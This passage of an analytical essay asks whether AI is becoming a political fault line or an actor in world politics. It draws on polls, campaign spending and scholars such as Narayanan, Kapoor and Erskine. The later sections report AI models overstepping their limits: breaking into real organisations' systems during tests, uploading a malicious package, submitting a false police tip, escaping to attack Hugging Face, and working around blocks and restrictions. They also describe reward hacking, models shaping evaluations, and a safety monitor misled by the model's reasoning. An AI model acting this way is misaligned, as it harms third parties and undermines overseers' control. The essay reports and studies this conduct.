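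How closely opinion on AI follows party depends on the question. An AP-NORC poll found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 8 October 2026). A Politico survey of 2,064 adults, conducted from 13 to 15 September, sorted people by their 2024 vote (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). An August survey asked 1,000 adults about data centres in their communities (Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 2026). *The AI Safety Majority*, a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

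| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | Los Angeles Times |
| Opposed to local data centres | 76% | 52% | Talking Points Memo |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk that AI causes human extinction | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |
| Development should pause | 58% | 44% | The Blaze |
| Powerful AI needs an off switch | 88% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |

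Hardly anyone in either party wants AI that people can't turn off. The parties differ more over how fast companies should develop AI and where to put the data centres.

Using AI does not make people its supporters either. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026, although Democrats have the lower opinion of it. The gap in use became statistically insignificant once they accounted for education, and it reversed when they also accounted for occupation and industry. They also found a new gap of 4.2 percentage points between the parties in how likely people thought they were to lose their jobs to AI. If AI permanently removes the jobs of some groups and enriches others, it could produce the kind of shock that Hooghe and Marks describe. So far, the division over AI has a weak social base, and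 income is the clearest part of it.

### A shared demand without a shared identity

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Yuval Noah Harari, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed, as did Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists.

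The range of signers shows that the demand is not confined to one party or country, but it also suggests that they share little else. *Cleavage Formation*, a recent book, treats collective identity as the link between people's social position and their political action. Socialists and Catholics had such an identity, with songs, holidays, newspapers and a good idea of who their opponents were, but nobody outside a small circle of readers identifies as a Terran.

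Even the people who build AI claim to be on the human side. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, replied that his company was "unapologetically on Team Humanity", according to International Viewpoint's *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies* (2026). Altman and his critics both want that label, so it doesn't distinguish them. Americans are also more concerned about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting by themselves, by 52% to 33% in the Quinnipiac University Poll.

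The political alliances changed quickly that month. Amodei proposed a slowdown with outside monitors for AI models, safety standards agreed among democracies, and later coordination with authoritarian governments. *Is AI About to Destroy Humanity?* (Feffer, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the proposal. International Viewpoint, a socialist magazine, also lists Bannon and the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren among those who wanted to slow or regulate AI. On the other side, it lists Trump, the Republican leadership, the investor David Sacks and Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang. Trump called the idea of limits part of a "SICK conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

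The people who want to slow AI down disagree about where its development should lead. Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, while Amodei wants to keep developing AI under better supervision. Members of this camp also don't reliably help one another, and Musk's view of AI was a poor predictor of which party he would support. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that he endorsed the slowdown and then spent roughly $224 million on Republicans in Texas alone.

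### Money and organisations

The quarrel comes closer to meeting the requirement of organisation than any other, at least in the United States. Two networks of political funding groups fought over AI in the 2026 congressional elections. Public First, which wants stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Scripps News had earlier reported, in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), that one Public First group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

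Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million to help him, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost. But OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future. In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI.

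These networks do not closely resemble the unions and churches of cleavage theory. A few rich donors and companies supply much of the money, and NDTV Profit describes both sides as promoters of AI. Both would count as Cosmists, or nearly so, by de Garis's definition. The networks also pulled back as the election approached. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that they had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

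Groups with ordinary members are smaller. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, has held modest protests in several countries. At AI companies, 1,300 researchers and other employees signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. Companies, investors and online enthusiasts support faster AI development, but there is no comparable protest movement on their side. In September, International Viewpoint found no mass response to the dangers of AI apart from many local protests against data centres.

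### Worry that does not decide votes

Opposition to AI has had the most success at the ballot box on the issue of data centres. In November 2026, voters approved 40 of 41 measures to restrict them or related facilities, according to an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo. The researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats for Congress, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This is some evidence that the issue affects voting independently of older divisions. But many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres, so some voters may have adopted the opinion of a candidate they already liked.

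People can also oppose a data centre without opposing AI. When the researchers asked people for their reasons, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity or water. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its makers. Most of the others might accept a data centre in another town.

The exit polls give less support to the idea that AI will reorganize American politics. CBS News reports in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but the economy was the most important issue, followed by the state of democracy. Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area and still voted Republican. Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI, and about four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party with it.

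Politicians may not be able to mobilize people over AI just by talking about it more. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and found widespread pessimism about jobs and considerable demand for government action. They then gave people competing political accounts of the economic effects of AI and automation, and measured their policy preferences and whether they signed online petitions. The accounts changed people's preferences in the expected direction but made them less willing to act. Support for the most extreme petitions also fell, so the two sides moved closer together.

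The experiment is good evidence that worry about AI does not automatically become a movement. But it appeared in March 2026, before most of the year's events, and it concerned jobs rather than extinction or a noisy data centre nearby. The data-centre votes suggest that people do act once the problem is near them and they know what to ask for.

AI may instead become another issue that the existing parties fight over. In *AIPolitics 18*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders wrote that AI had "bisected" the main division in American politics. In *AIPolitics 19*, Saunders (2026) clarified that he meant factions within the elite rather than voters, and said he expected existing divisions to absorb AI. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied how this could happen in state legislatures, where early AI policy seemed bipartisan. If it does happen, party will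 explain people's positions on AI, and the dispute will not meet the condition that a new fault line must predict something the old ones do not.

### One quarrel or many

For this division to be a fault line in world politics, people on the same side would also have to help each other across borders. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey in 32 countries, found that opinions depend heavily on where people live. People in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely to think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. Worldwide, excitement and nervousness were almost equally common, and the same people often felt both.

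This pattern looks a little like Huntington's West against the rest, but it groups Latin America with most of Asia, which his theory doesn't predict. Income or trust in government may explain it better. Southeast Asians are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Ipsos asked about everyday products and services, so its results can't show how many Indonesians or Germans would ban superintelligence.

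National loyalty affects even people who share the same fear. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that in 25 countries, more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. Most Americans in the September CBS News poll wanted to slow AI down, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Someone who holds both opinions is not yet on the same side as a Chinese citizen who wants to slow AI down.

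Scientists such as Yao and Bengio, who signed the same document, form a camp that crosses borders. Most other people argue about AI within their own countries, over local jobs, electricity bills and politicians. An American campaign would be much stronger evidence of a common side if it accepted a slower American AI industry in order to help Chinese campaigners win the same restrictions.

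## The view that AI is not an actor at all

De Garis's Cosmists and Terrans disagree about whether to build superhuman machines, but both assume that such machines would have their own aims. Other scholars think this assumption is mistaken. In their view, AI could affect who wins in world politics without taking a side, as the printing press did in the Reformation, when both Catholics and Protestants used it.

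Scholars can deny that AI is an actor without thinking it weak or useless, and most who do so expect it to change societies a great deal. In *VET*, Morris (2026) sorts public claims about AI by valence (positive or negative), effectiveness and trajectory, and treats "AI Denial" and "AI Normalcy" as separate narratives.

### Large models as social technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argues that AI is not an actor. It compares large models with two kinds of older invention. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and internet search, let people use what others have learned. Social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, let large numbers of people coordinate.

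Social technologies work by compressing information. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can buy less of it without knowing about the drought that caused the shortage. Compression also loses information. Before 2008, central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building.

A large language model compresses human writing in a similar way, by estimating which words are likely to follow which. Users can then search, summarize and rework what people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. The chatbot seems like a single conversation partner because people find it hard to think about large systems except through characters, and Farrell and colleagues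 call chatbots the successors of Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

*AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Farrell and Shalizi, calls it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Its main example is government, where some enthusiasts expect AI agents to carry out a leader's orders exactly, without officials who distort them. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI plan, reportedly went further and said of future institutions, "It's going to be AI as governments."

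Farrell and Shalizi answer with the case of China, where senior Communist Party officials have judged provincial administrators by statistics such as economic growth, which the administrators learned to manipulate. If their superiors switch to reports from a language model, the administrators can manipulate the documents that the model reads, so the contest would still be between people, now conducted through AI.

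This is a useful warning for anyone who attributes a government's decision to its AI. But the Science article's description of models fits the chatbots of early 2025 better than the AI agents of late 2026. Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models "simply sample and generate text". AI agents now use the results of one step to decide on the next, and the fact that a system produces one word at a time doesn't show how far ahead it can plan. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026) objects to a cruder version of the argument, in which critics call AI a word-guessing program and treat questions about its abilities as settled.

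### Companies and states are also made of rules and people

Farrell and colleagues note that people easily treat markets and states as agents, and that companies can even be legal persons. They mean this as a warning, but scholars of international relations have good reasons to count states as actors, because a state can make a promise, break it and respond to a threat. *The Digital Gorilla* uses the same comparison with companies to argue that some AI systems are actors too.

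Some of the older technologies on Farrell and colleagues' list can be negotiated with, and others can't. Governments negotiate all the time with the European Commission, which is a bureaucracy, but nobody can negotiate with a printing press or the wheat market. Calling AI a social technology therefore leaves open whether it is more like the wheat market or the Commission.

Farrell and Shalizi could reply that only the people inside a bureaucracy have intentions. They write that bureaucracies and markets, like current AI, have nothing one could reasonably call intentionality. This reply is consistent, but it would exclude states as well as AI, and a theory of world politics that leaves out states would have little use. One could instead say that a state is an actor because its officials set its goals and can revise them. By that standard, an AI agent would need goals of its own, since it has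 no officials.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) raises a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" for a grant proposal, partly to tie together unrelated research problems. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match photographs of faces and generate text. If Bender is right, "AI" is a loose category, like "machinery", and cannot take a side in a war.

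This is a good argument against treating all AI as one party, but it doesn't rule out individual AI systems as actors. The word "company" covers both a village bakery and an oil giant with its own foreign policy, and the bakery's lack of influence doesn't stop the oil giant from being an actor.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by studying how people adopt technologies. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) opposes treating AI like "a separate species". By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will decide what AI does to society, and that its largest effects will take decades. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

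The essay separates what an AI system is capable of from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. People who fear losing control of AI imagine a chain of events:

1. AI systems become more capable.
2. Their capabilities give them power.
3. Humans lose control of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may grow indefinitely. Those who expect superintelligence usually think greater capability will inevitably bring power, so they try to make powerful systems share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining power. Companies can limit a system's access, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. If this works, an AI system could be highly capable without becoming a party in world politics, because it would have access only to what people allowed.

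They also expect organizations to filter out dangerous systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. A system that interprets orders this literally would therefore never be put in charge of anything important.

The argument is convincing for mistakes that are easy to see and harm the owner, but less so for an AI system that behaves well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, which is some evidence against their confidence. They could fairly answer that no single barrier is enough, which is why they want stronger defences at the places an escaped system might attack.

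Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, since a badly run power station mainly endangers the country that built it. Narayanan and Kapoor think most AI resembles nuclear power in this way, and their reassurance about races between countries depends on that resemblance. But their essay explicitly leaves out military AI, and a fault line in world politics concerns war and alliances, where nuclear weapons may be the better comparison.

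Narayanan and Kapoor also think treating AI as a common enemy could be harmful. Defending against a superintelligence would require humanity to unite and put AI under central control. If AI is a normal technology, the greater danger comes from people who use it for terrorism, repression or profit, and central control would give some of those people more power. The best protection would then be to spread power and resources widely, often by making advanced AI more available. But if AI systems can become independent actors, wide availability makes them harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that no compromise can reconcile central control with wide availability.

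### The position after a year of rapid progress

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor tried to clear up misunderstandings of their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expected AI's effects to be slow even if the technology improved quickly, because organizations, laws and habits change slowly. They had not predicted that AI would stop improving, so they did not think a disappointing model supported their view or a breakthrough weakened it. That November, Kapoor and others published *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint statement with forecasters who had described a much faster and more dangerous future.

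A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organization and restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they still think the pace of societal change will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on AI's capabilities.

Kapoor and colleagues chart opinions on two scales, one for how seriously people take AI's potential and one for how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many heads of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second because they expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues place some of the industry's fiercest critics with them, since these critics also think everything depends on how capable AI becomes. In the opposite corner are people who want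 to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues themselves take both potential and obstacles seriously. For example, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so they ask how regulators could speed up trials without making them less safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor's biggest change has been to focus more on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that makes AI better. In 2025, they said they barely discussed it because a better technical design could not overcome obstacles outside the system. By November 2026, measuring progress towards it was the first item on their research agenda. They see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks that are easy to check and its results on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests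 with newer models.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the original essay, objects that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because a new actor can also emerge slowly. The East India Company was a trading venture long before it ruled much of India.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises another difficulty. When machines replaced muscle power, people turned to work that needed brains. If machines replace brain power as well, it is unclear what people would turn to. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. But the obstacles that slow AI down are largely people, such as regulators, managers and judges. If they hand their own decisions to AI, they may no longer limit its power.

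### What scholars of international relations say

Most research on AI in international relations does not posit a new kind of actor. Bode (2024), in *AI Technologies and International Relations*, reviews this research to see whether AI requires new concepts. The research concentrates on the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics, and mostly applies established ideas to them. In strategic studies, some scholars treat technology as a neutral tool that states use. Others think it develops by its own logic and that states can only adapt. Neither group sees an urgent need for new concepts.

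Bode finds more innovation in three newer lines of research. One rethinks what technology is, another looks beyond the idea of an AI arms race, and the third identifies everyone involved in governing AI. Even scholars searching for overlooked actors thus look mainly for people and organizations. But the review appeared in 2024, before AI agents could do much by themselves, and the concepts scholars use are only weak evidence of what AI is. Scholars of international relations also paid little attention to multinational companies until those companies had become powerful.

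*Charting AI IR* (Baele and Bukhari, 2024) introduces a collection of articles on whether AI is revolutionary for world politics. It begins with a survey of 480 AI researchers, 73% of whom thought AI was likely to bring change on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Baele and Bukhari nevertheless conclude, much like RAND's commentary, that AI seems to sharpen existing rivalries more than it upsets the international system.

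In the same collection, Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen argue that social and institutional factors are more likely than technological ones to produce geopolitical change. They compare current writing on AI with early writing on cyber conflict, which predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" from the features of the technology, with little evidence of how people would use it.

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay (2023) explains in more detail why institutions matter. He criticizes the assumption that machines will simply replace soldiers and commanders. A decision needs data, a prediction, a judgment and an action. AI makes prediction easier, which makes data, judgment and action more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. A weather model can predict rain, but it can't decide whether someone should carry an umbrella, because that depends on how much the person minds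 getting wet.

Businesses can supply good data and clear judgments because they operate under laws, contracts and shared technical standards. War undermines these conditions. Wars are rare and differ from one another, enemies deceive each other, and even allies disagree about what they want. Lindsay recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's planned missile defence system. Parnas argued that nobody could make its software reliable, since no test could reproduce a real attack and the enemy could change its weapons when it attacked.

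According to Lindsay, military AI should therefore work best on stable, well-defined problems, such as many in logistics and administration. Armed forces that adopt it may need more people and procedures to manage it. On this account, an army's AI is part of a large organization, and an enemy has no reason to treat it as a separate party.

Some of the argument is out of date. In 2023, Lindsay described artificial general intelligence as science fiction and said that machine learning handles long chains of reasoning badly when they need background knowledge. AI agents have since become much better at such reasoning. Lindsay's point about judgment depends less on the state of the technology, because greater ability doesn't settle what is worth fighting for. But Lindsay defines judgment as ranking outcomes by preference. If Amodei is right that training can give models persistent motives, an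 AI system could have such a ranking, though perhaps not the one its commander would choose.

### Who answers for what AI does

There is also a political reason to avoid calling AI an actor, since blaming "the AI" can shield the people who built and supervised it. Farrell and colleagues similarly complain that the technology industry often reduces political questions to a battle between machines and humans. This hides the older question of which people gain and which lose.

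Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. His position conflicts with that of Salib and Goldstein, who want AIs to be able to own property and make contracts.

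Griziotti (2026) makes a more radical version of the objection in *How to Survive Artificial Intelligence*. He rejects the framing of "AI vs. the human" and asks who builds AI, in whose interests and within what relations of power. His examples include Lavender and Where's Daddy?, two systems that the Israeli military has used in selecting targets. A division between humans and machines explains very little for someone on a target list, because humans both use the weapon and are its targets.

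But Griziotti also wants to study effects that go beyond what anyone intended and come from the interaction of algorithms, infrastructure and society. He thinks reducing AI to a statistical algorithm is as misleading as describing it as a superhuman threat.

Calling something an actor doesn't have to excuse anyone else. Employees are actors, yet the law often makes employers pay for harm their employees cause at work. Courts can fine a company and also convict its directors. A government could likewise treat an escaped AI agent as an independent actor when predicting what it will do next, and still hold its maker liable for the escape.

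Granting AI legal personhood is riskier than calling it an "actor", because personhood can change who pays for the harm it causes. Owners of a limited company usually lose no more than they invested, even if the company does far more damage. An AI company could try something similar by setting up its AI system as a legal person with few assets, so that victims could sue nobody able to compensate them. The Pope's warning is strongest against such an arrangement. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by passing laws that require insurance or keep the maker liable.

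Insisting that a human is behind every AI action can also cause harm. If Beijing assumed that Washington had ordered the break-in at the Chinese power grid, it might retaliate against people who were themselves trying to stop the AI agent. Investigators need to be able to conclude that nobody gave the order, even if somebody was negligent.

### Evidence that would count against the view

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They say AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They narrow the second prediction by discounting experiments in which an AI persuades people to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly. They also admit that they haven't settled how much allowance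 to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience.

They also name rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks as a warning sign, because it would undermine their claim that institutions have time to respond. In the 2025 guide, they concede that their thesis might be wrong, that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly.

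Farrell and Shalizi aim to describe how AI and institutions affect each other, which makes their work useful to people who disagree with them about whether AI could become an actor. They offer no comparable test, and say they are neither testing their approach against accounts of AGI nor trying to predict the future.

Narayanan and Kapoor's tests would show whether AI was becoming more powerful than they expect, but not whether it was an actor. A system's skill at forecasting elections, for example, does not show whether it has goals, even if it outperforms every intelligence agency. The 2025 Science article is more relevant because it lists what intelligent agents do. They perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise them as evidence arrives, and then design new goals. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do all this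 one day, but in March 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from it. An AI system that reliably did these things, including setting goals that nobody had given it, would be an agent in the sense that they said large models were not.

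## Whether today's AI systems pass the tests for an actor

When Farrell and colleagues judged existing AI systems in early 2025, they had little behaviour outside laboratories to go by. But during 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers and sent a false tip to the police, and Albania had an AI system with the title of minister. Whether any of these systems counts as an actor depends partly on how demanding the standard is. Toni Erskine, a political scientist at the Australian National University, has worked out the most demanding one.

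### Erskine's three kinds of moral agent

In the 2024 article *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine asks what a machine would need to be a moral agent, meaning something that can have duties and deserve blame. A moral agent need not be good. A government that starts an unjust war is still a moral agent, which is why it makes sense to condemn it.

A moral agent must be able to deliberate, to reflect on its own conduct and reasons (which Erskine calls reflexivity), and to act on the result. Some human beings, such as toddlers, lack these capacities and are not assigned duties. But the threshold is fairly low. Erskine, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, points out that ordinary adults meet it even though they know little, reason badly and depend on others.

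Individual people are "flesh-and-blood" moral agents. Organisations can be "institutional" ones if they have five features:

- an identity that is more than the sum of their members' identities
- a way of making decisions that can commit the group to a policy some or all members would not have chosen, and that lets it evaluate its reasons
- ways of turning decisions into action
- an identity that lasts over time
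- a conception of themselves as a unit

Most states, multinational companies and non-governmental organisations have all five. The G7 does not, because it has no formal structure for making decisions as a body, so any praise or blame has to go to its member governments.

Erskine's remaining category, the "synthetic" moral agent, had no members when she wrote. She thinks a machine could qualify in principle, and that the main obstacle is autonomy. The Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots down missiles, can find a target, track it, fire and check whether it has destroyed it, all without human help. Erskine regards the autonomy attributed to such weapons as very weak and merely reactive, because the gun follows rules that engineers wrote. Reflexive autonomy would require a machine to evaluate and revise its rules, so that it could have chosen differently for its own reasons. Until a machine can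 do this, Erskine argues, its plans and preferences are those of the people who built and operate it.

An actor does not have to be conscious. Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, wrote in 1999 that "states are people too", but later worried that a state without a collective consciousness would be only an impoverished kind of person. In *Moral Agents, ‘Living Machines’, but Not People* (2026), Erskine credits Wendt with showing that the agency of states need not be a metaphor, but thinks his slogan anticipated a step backwards, in which scholars defend that agency by showing how closely states resemble human beings. She would rather accept that some agents are not like people at all. If she is right, neither a lack of feelings nor an ability to chat like a friend determines whether a machine is an actor.

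A synthetic moral agent might still be difficult to deal with. States restrain themselves in war partly because they hope their enemies will do the same, and Erskine doubts that the same hope would motivate something that cannot suffer. Kissinger and colleagues worried similarly about an enemy that feels no pain.

The four marks of an actor are easier to meet than Erskine's test for a moral agent. A toddler who grabs a biscuit has a goal that no one assigned, but no one would hold the child morally responsible. Similarly, an AI system that pursued a fixed aim of its own and could never question it would fail Erskine's test but still be an actor, and governments might have to plan around it.

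### Goals of its own

When an AI system does damage that nobody ordered, the cause may be an accident, such as mistaking one computer for another. The system may also be doing its assigned task by means its makers did not want, or pursuing a goal of its own. Only in the last case would it have the first mark of an actor.

The most detailed evidence comes from tests of Anthropic's Claude models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that models had gained unauthorized access to three organisations' systems. The tests asked each model to retrieve secret information in a fictional scenario. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*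 (2026).

At first, Anthropic regarded these cases as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind in September, in a longer assessment that added a fourth incident. There, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

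One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers re-ran parts of the test with added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Of the cases Anthropic studied in depth, this one comes closest to an accident, though a careful person would have checked before attacking.

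Claude Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. It uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers worldwide install software. When researchers re-ran this test too, with clearer evidence that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause real harm, but it mostly continued anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original run, it several times responded to signs that it was on the real internet by noting that its next step would work whether or not the environment was simulated.

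Anthropic found no evidence in any of the incidents that a model had goals beyond its assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. By this account, Mythos 5 used unacceptable means in pursuing its assigned task.

Cases that Anthropic disclosed in October mostly fit the same description. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) describes one from 18 July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form there saying that it might have information. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents*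 (2026). In two other cases, models obtained public data without paying the usual fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in finding that its products are reckless rather than rebellious. In its favour, it replaced its first account with a less flattering one, published the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and gave METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate. But a model's motives are hard to establish even with full access. Mythos 5's own explanations are poor evidence, because it was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outsider would see its answers.

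The faulty connection also doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate one, in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model still took a series of unauthorized actions.

There is some evidence that AI systems can pursue goals nobody assigned them. Anthropic's alignment researchers have compiled case studies in which a model follows its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model, shaping an evaluation or steering a human colleague. These cases and the earlier blackmail experiments are the best reason to think that AI systems could acquire the first mark. But they do not yet show that a model keeps a goal from one task to the next, and Anthropic reports substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour on the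 original blackmail tests. Other governments would have little reason to plan around a motive that the next version may not have.

Erskine's argument also doesn't fully account for these incidents. She attributes a machine's preferences to its engineers until the machine can revise them, but no engineer at Anthropic wanted Mythos 5 to be reckless. Anthropic found no single cause. For related behaviour, in which models try to get out of their test environments, it suspects reward hacking, or earning a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the task. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and none of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus that researchers had trained to be more willing to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This kind of recklessness is more like a bad habit than something the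 engineers wanted or the model deliberately chose, and a habit can make a system dangerous without making it want anything from other parties.

### Autonomy

Erskine distinguishes freedom, the ability to act without someone else's permission, from reflexive autonomy. A soldier with a gun to her head can still think for herself, but she isn't free to refuse an order. By contrast, people give today's AI agents a lot of room to act, but there is little sign that the agents act for reasons of their own.

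Today's AI systems can have considerable room to act. In the four incidents, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no human intervened between the model's steps. An employee who worked alone for that long, chose the methods and got around obstacles would seem fairly independent.

But the models depended on their maker, Anthropic, for almost everything. They ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public products because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic later checked one of these safeguards, a program that reviews each action before an AI agent takes it, and found that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions. The model often responded to a block by trying something similar, which the program also blocked.

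Another monitor did much worse, flagging only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It also read the model's reasoning, which led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the figure rose to about 50%. Human control over AI agents therefore depends partly on other AI systems that an agent's own words can mislead. This weakens the owner's control, but the owner can still shut the agent down.

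Unlike the more independent armed groups, Mythos 5 also could not support itself. During the incident, it looked for money to pay for something it needed for the task, but failed to get any. It had no computers of its own. Its maker could change how its successors behave. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models' rate is still worryingly high, but a government that could change its proxy's temperament with each new generation of fighters would have little trouble keeping it dependent.

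In one of the incidents, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. When it later recognized its mistake, it immediately stopped the attack. This is close to the reflexive autonomy Erskine asks for, because the model examined its reasons, found them bad and changed its conduct. However, when researchers re-ran parts of the incident, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs, and Anthropic concluded that the good outcome may have been luck.

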